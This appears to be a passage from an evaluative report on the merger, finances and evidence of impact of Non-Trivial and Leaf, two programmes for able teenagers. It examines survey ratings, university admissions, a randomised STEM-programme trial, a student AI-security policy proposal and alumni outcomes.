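Leaf began in Britain under Jamie Harris, another former teacher. In *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf programmes*, Harris described it as an independent non-profit for very able teenagers who want to work out how they could do the most good. At the time, it ran a summer fellowship for 16- to 18-year-olds in the UK. Leaf (2026) now advertises online courses, including "The Mathematics of Morality" and "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI", with live seminars led by students from leading universities. The courses take a few hours a week and involve much more discussion and less original research than Non-Trivial's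 fellowship.

Leaf also had money troubles. In *Leaf Courses*, Boucher asked for £70,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, to expand Leaf's work in 2025. He wrote that Leaf still relied mostly on a grant from early 2023, that one funder had turned it down, and that its future was uncertain. Donations, he said, would let him commit to Leaf without looking for another job. The application raised nothing. By the summer of 2025, Boucher was leading Leaf without secure funding, while Non-Trivial had the promise of funding but needed a leader.

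Leaf also had income from tuition, which Non-Trivial lacked. Parents pay on a sliding scale, and anyone who asks can take part free, as about 40% did in winter 2026. Parents paid Leaf £16,616 in 2024. In 2026 they paid $45,000 for the winter cohort and $59,000 for the summer one. After direct costs, this left about $29,000 towards Leaf's general running costs. That sum is less than a tenth of what Non-Trivial's 2026 programmes cost. Tuition makes Leaf's finances less fragile, but it could not replace Carina's funding.

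Leaf and Non-Trivial joined up gradually. In late 2025, Leaf was looking for student facilitators at American universities and advice on expanding in the US, and it listed Non-Trivial as one of the places it could refer its best alumni. *Do you know exceptional high school students*, the two organisations' joint appeal for applicants to their early 2026 programmes, still described formal integration as only a possibility. They ran separate cohorts that winter, but Leaf's participants gained a direct route into Non-Trivial's Research Foundations Program.

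By the autumn of 2026, Non-Trivial had moved under Leaf's American charity, Leaf Inc. Boucher leads both organisations full time, with Harris, Joy Weirsum and McIntyre as advisers. Experienced facilitators now run Leaf's courses and manage and train Non-Trivial's staff. The organisations share an alumni database and a Discord community, which Boucher uses to pass on opportunities, but they still recruit separately and run different programmes. Non-Trivial remains free, although it accepts donations from families.

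### McIntyre at GovAI

McIntyre is now a Research Scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. His GovAI profile describes his work as "developing new projects to strengthen the AI governance ecosystem". He did similar work at 80,000 Hours and Non-Trivial, where he built programmes for other people to use. GovAI's *Research Scholar* describes a year-long post in which scholars can do research, advise policymakers, or start and manage practical projects. McIntyre's profile lists no publications and does not name his projects. He has apparently not announced a later post. The 2026 announcement that lists him as an adviser to Non-Trivial does not mention the board seat he had planned to keep.

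## The 2026 programmes and the evidence of results

Non-Trivial accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants (13.9%) to its Research Foundations Program of February and March 2026, and 417 of those accepted finished. The summer fellowship then took 137 people from 26 countries, of whom 125 completed a project. The fellowship was still smaller than in 2023 or 2024.

The median puzzle-test score of those accepted for the foundations programme was just below the 99.9th percentile for adults, higher than in any earlier cohort. Still, the test seems to miss some good candidates. In *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* (2026), Sam Smith, who runs Leaf's courses, reports that 43 Leaf graduates went on to the foundations programme, including 23 whom Non-Trivial had at first rejected but accepted after they did well at Leaf.

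The two programmes together cost about $300,000, or $2,400 for each of the 125 fellows who finished. That figure is too high in one way, because it assigns none of the cost to the roughly 290 people who finished only the foundations programme. But it is probably too low overall. The $300,000 covers programmes that ran from February to August, and Non-Trivial has not said whether it includes Boucher's salary, software or legal work. Leaf's figures for the same year explicitly exclude general running costs. Non-Trivial's whole annual budget was about $800,000 when it advertised for a new chief executive in 2025, which comes to $6,400 for each of the same 125 fellows.

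The $300,000 also looks too small to include the $2,000 scholarship that fellows received in 2025, which alone would have cost $250,000. In 2026 Non-Trivial awarded $42,000 in scholarships to the winners and $21,000 in project grants, and the sponsored topic awards added $7,000. It probably no longer pays every fellow.

### What fellows thought of it

If so, fellows did not hold it against the programme, because the ratings went up.

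| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows who finished | 161 | 132 | 125 |
| Likelihood to recommend (out of 10) | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Good use of time (out of 10) | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.0 |

Non-Trivial also reports a net promoter score of +75.6 for 2026. Companies use this measure to track customer loyalty. It is the percentage of respondents who answer 9 or 10 to the question about recommending the programme, minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. At least three-quarters of those who replied must therefore have given a 9 or 10.

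People who drop out usually miss the final survey, which makes averages look better. This hardly matters for the fellowship, since even if all 12 people who left had given it a 3, its average recommendation score would fall only from 9.2 to about 8.7. If the 115 people who left the foundations programme had also given it a 3, its average would fall from 8.8 to about 7.5.

The bigger problem is that nearly all programmes like this score about 9. Leaf reported an average of around 9 for its 2024 courses and noted that Non-Trivial, the EA Global conferences and the movement's online discussion courses scored much the same. Hurford's worry about good students who want authority figures to like them applies to surveys too. A 9 shows that fellows were glad they took part, but they could be just as glad about a programme that didn't change what they did afterwards.

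Ratings are more useful for comparing parts of the same programme. Non-Trivial rewrote three worksheets in 2024 to help fellows choose better projects, and the average usefulness rating for worksheets rose from 6.8 to 7.8. Fellows' rating of how likely they were to stay in touch with friends they had made also rose, from 6.3 to 7.5. Staying in touch could matter a lot if they later work together.

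Non-Trivial had a better measure in its Demo Day scores. In 2024, 18% of projects scored above 8 out of 10, and it aimed for 30% in 2025. Staff score the projects with advice from experts, so the scores aren't independent, but fellows aren't judging their own work. Non-Trivial did not include the share of projects scoring above 8 in its 2026 results.

### Test scores and university places

Non-Trivial states on its fundraising page, under "Proven outcomes", that 57% of its fellows attend an Ivy League university or one of the world's top ten. The figure comes from the 2024 review, which gives 67% for the 2023 fellows (32 of 48) and 43% for the 2024 fellows (16 of 37), or 48 of 85 overall. Pooling the two years hides a drop of 24 percentage points, a little more than chance would usually produce. Non-Trivial did not explain the drop.

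The 85 are fewer than a third of the 293 fellows who finished in those years. Some of the others were still at school, and some did not reply. Non-Trivial sent an "impact survey" to 176 fellows from its first cohorts and 278 people who had finished the introductory programme in 2024. Of these, 164 (36%) answered. People who have just got into Harvard are probably more willing to fill in a survey about their achievements than people who were rejected everywhere they applied.

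The larger difficulty is that Non-Trivial selects people who are good at hard puzzles, and such people tend to get into good universities with or without the fellowship. Fellows from 2023 who reported an SAT score averaged 1564 out of 1600. Among the 2024 fellows who reported a score in the main American school mathematics competition, 84% had qualified for its second round. Non-Trivial doesn't teach for either test.

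The review reports that four of the 20 people (20%) from the 2024 introductory programme who had a university place were going to an Ivy League or top-ten university, compared with 43% of that year's fellows. This is weak evidence of the fellowship's effect, because Non-Trivial had chosen the fellows because they looked stronger, and the comparison group was small.

A randomised trial in the United States gives an idea of how much of such a figure can come from selection. In *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (2022), Cohodes, Ho and Robles studied three science and engineering programmes that an elite technical university ran for high school students. One lasted six weeks on campus and another lasted one week. The third was mostly online and spread over six months, with projects, student mentors and a short visit. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM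 Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*, 2,084 students took part between 2014 and 2016, most of them Black or Hispanic.

The university wanted its strongest applicants to get a place, so the researchers couldn't assign places purely by lottery. In 2015 and 2016, a committee first ranked the applicants. Those at the top entered a lottery between the three programmes, and the rest entered a lottery between the online programme and no programme. The online programme therefore had a direct control group in those years, while estimates for the other two need extra assumptions.

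In the results that J-PAL summarises, 49% of the control group enrolled at one of the most competitive American colleges. Being offered a place on the online programme raised this by 10 percentage points. Its organisers could therefore have advertised that 59% of their students went to top colleges, close to Non-Trivial's 57%, although most of those students would have done so without the programme.

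The 10 points are real, though, so short programmes for clever teenagers can make a difference. Cohodes and colleagues found that 52% of the control group earned a science or engineering degree within six years, compared with 64% of those offered either campus programme. The figure for the online programme was 55%, too small a difference to rule out chance. The researchers think the main cause was that students learned more about how admissions work and applied to more ambitious colleges. Non-Trivial's fellows probably need that kind of help less, since so many already have near-perfect test scores, and the programme does not aim to get them into Harvard.

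### The AI security proposal

Evidence that the fellowship changes what people want to work on would be more relevant. The clearest published case is from the summer of 2023, when a team of three wrote a policy proposal on information security at AI companies. They won first prize in both the main competition and the AI Governance Grand Challenge, receiving $17,000 in total.

The team worried mainly that someone would steal a model's weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training, which determine how it behaves. A thief who has the weights can run the model outside the company's control and cheaply retrain it to ignore its safety restrictions. Strong security is expensive and can slow research, so a company that neglects it may get ahead of one that doesn't. The team concluded that all the leading developers had to be secure, even where this went against their commercial interests.

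The team proposed borrowing methods from industries that already face skilled and patient attackers. Nuclear security, for example, uses two-party control, so no one can carry out a sensitive action alone. The team wanted three AI companies to adopt such practices by the end of 2025, the whole frontier industry to commit to them by 2027, and governments to enforce them by 2030. They put companies first because that was faster, but recognised that self-regulation would not last long under pressure to cut costs. The standard would apply only to the people and systems involved in the most advanced models, and reviewers would update it twice a year.

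This is good work for school pupils, and the sequence makes sense. It is weaker on why any company would go first. The team mainly hoped that seven companies, which had already made vague security commitments to the White House, might welcome a concrete way to keep them. They acknowledged that they had looked only briefly at whether American government security reviews work well. They had planned a survey and a report next, but in January 2024 one member wrote that they had not found the time and did not expect to in the coming year.

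The same member had described what the fellowship did for them in a comment on *Two positions at Non-Trivial*, McIntyre's 2023 job advertisement. They had been interested in cybersecurity and finance, but now planned to work on AI safety, "or whatever's high impact while still being fun", and were continuing with projects on AI security. They said the fellowship had made them much more confident and shown them that nothing was stopping them from contributing straight away. They found the advice from McIntyre and the facilitators especially valuable.

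The member wrote this within months of winning, to encourage people to apply for jobs at Non-Trivial, so it is hardly neutral. Moving from cybersecurity to the security of AI companies is also a fairly small change. But it is a specific change of plan, in a direction that Non-Trivial's funders at the time would have wanted, and the member attributes it to the fellowship.

The fellowship's influence is harder to judge in other cases. Another fellow's forum profile lists a project on the dangers of more precise nuclear weapons, followed by a course on AI safety. The fellow is now a mathematics student interested in AI safety "pipelines", the programmes that bring people into the field. The fellowship may have prompted this interest, or the later course may have been the main influence.

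### What alumni did next

In its 2024 review, Non-Trivial thought it was too early to judge its direct impact. By autumn 2026, it had worked with Leaf to track over 500 recent alumni and found that more than 40 had been staff members, organisers or fellows at organisations connected with effective altruism or AI safety.

Some of these people joined programmes such as MATS, SPAR and ERA, or went to Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. Others went into biosecurity or ran effective altruism groups at universities such as Oxford and Berkeley. The two organisations also list dozens of publications, medals at science fairs and olympiads, and several new charities, including global health charities that operate in more than one country.

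Forty out of 500 is 8%, which would be impressive for people who were recently at school, but the totals combine Leaf and Non-Trivial. In 2026, 684 people finished Leaf's selective courses, more than five times the number of Non-Trivial fellows, so many of the 40 may never have taken part in Non-Trivial. The count also treats the organiser of a student group the same as a researcher at Redwood. And alumni who stay in touch are easier to trace, and probably more committed, than those who don't.

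Three notable claims about alumni lack the details needed to check them. Non-Trivial said in 2023 that alumni had co-authored a report for the United Nations, and the following year it added a publication at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2026 Non-Trivial and Leaf said that an alum had written an AI law signed by a state governor. They have not published the title of the report or the paper, or named the state, so readers cannot tell whether the alum wrote the bill or helped with a few clauses, or whether the paper appeared at the main conference or at one of its much less selective workshops. The fundraising page also refers to UN "reports", although the original claim mentioned only one.

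There is a little testimony from outside. A commenter on the 2024 review, who had met alumni while working at 80,000 Hours and had just donated, was "hugely impressed" by them. Non-Trivial seemed to have been either their first contact with the movement's ideas or their first real chance to act on them. Similarly, according to *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort*, half of Leaf's participants reported no contact in the previous three months with 80,000 Hours, Non-Trivial or several similar sources. Many of them might have come across these ideas at university anyway, in which case the programmes introduced them a year or two earlier.

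### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

Leaf once tried to measure its effect by comparing participants in its Changemakers Fellowship, a residential programme that drew 755 applicants in 2023, with applicants who had only just missed out. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (2024), by Jamie Harris, reports that he worked with Michael Noetel to survey both groups three months later and adjusted statistically for the remaining differences between them.

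Harris called the results "disappointing". There was some evidence of positive changes, but less than he had hoped given the programme's cost. He guessed the programme was about a third as cost-effective as the previous year's residential, even though he had more experience and had spent more time on it. He stopped planning residential programmes and moved to online courses, which cost about £250 per fellow in early 2024.

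This is probably the most relevant study for Non-Trivial, since the teenagers and the aims were so similar, and some of the same people attended both programmes. It should lower expectations somewhat, but three months is a short time, and a week or two of talks and discussion is different from eight weeks on a research project. Harris preferred the online courses partly because participants reported changing their plans about as often as the residential fellows had, at a much lower cost, though he had no comparison group for the online courses.

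Near misses are not a perfect comparison either. In *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive*, the organisers of an effective altruism fellowship at Yale wrote that they suspected rejection itself makes people less likely to get involved. If so, a programme could appear to inspire the people it accepts partly because it discouraged those it rejected. After two years, the organisers also found no evidence that their interview scores predicted which applicants would become most engaged.

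Non-Trivial has enough applicants to produce better evidence than this. It could take 400 people close to the cut-off for the foundations programme, admit 200 of them by lottery, and contact everyone again after three or four years. If 20% of those without a place had gone on to work on a pressing global problem, a study of that size would probably detect a rise to 32% among those admitted, though it could easily miss a rise to 25%. Rejection might still discourage some people, but the two groups would at least have started out equally talented. The lottery would cost almost nothing, since Non-Trivial already rejects most applicants. Most of the expense would come from keeping track of 400 people as they leave home.
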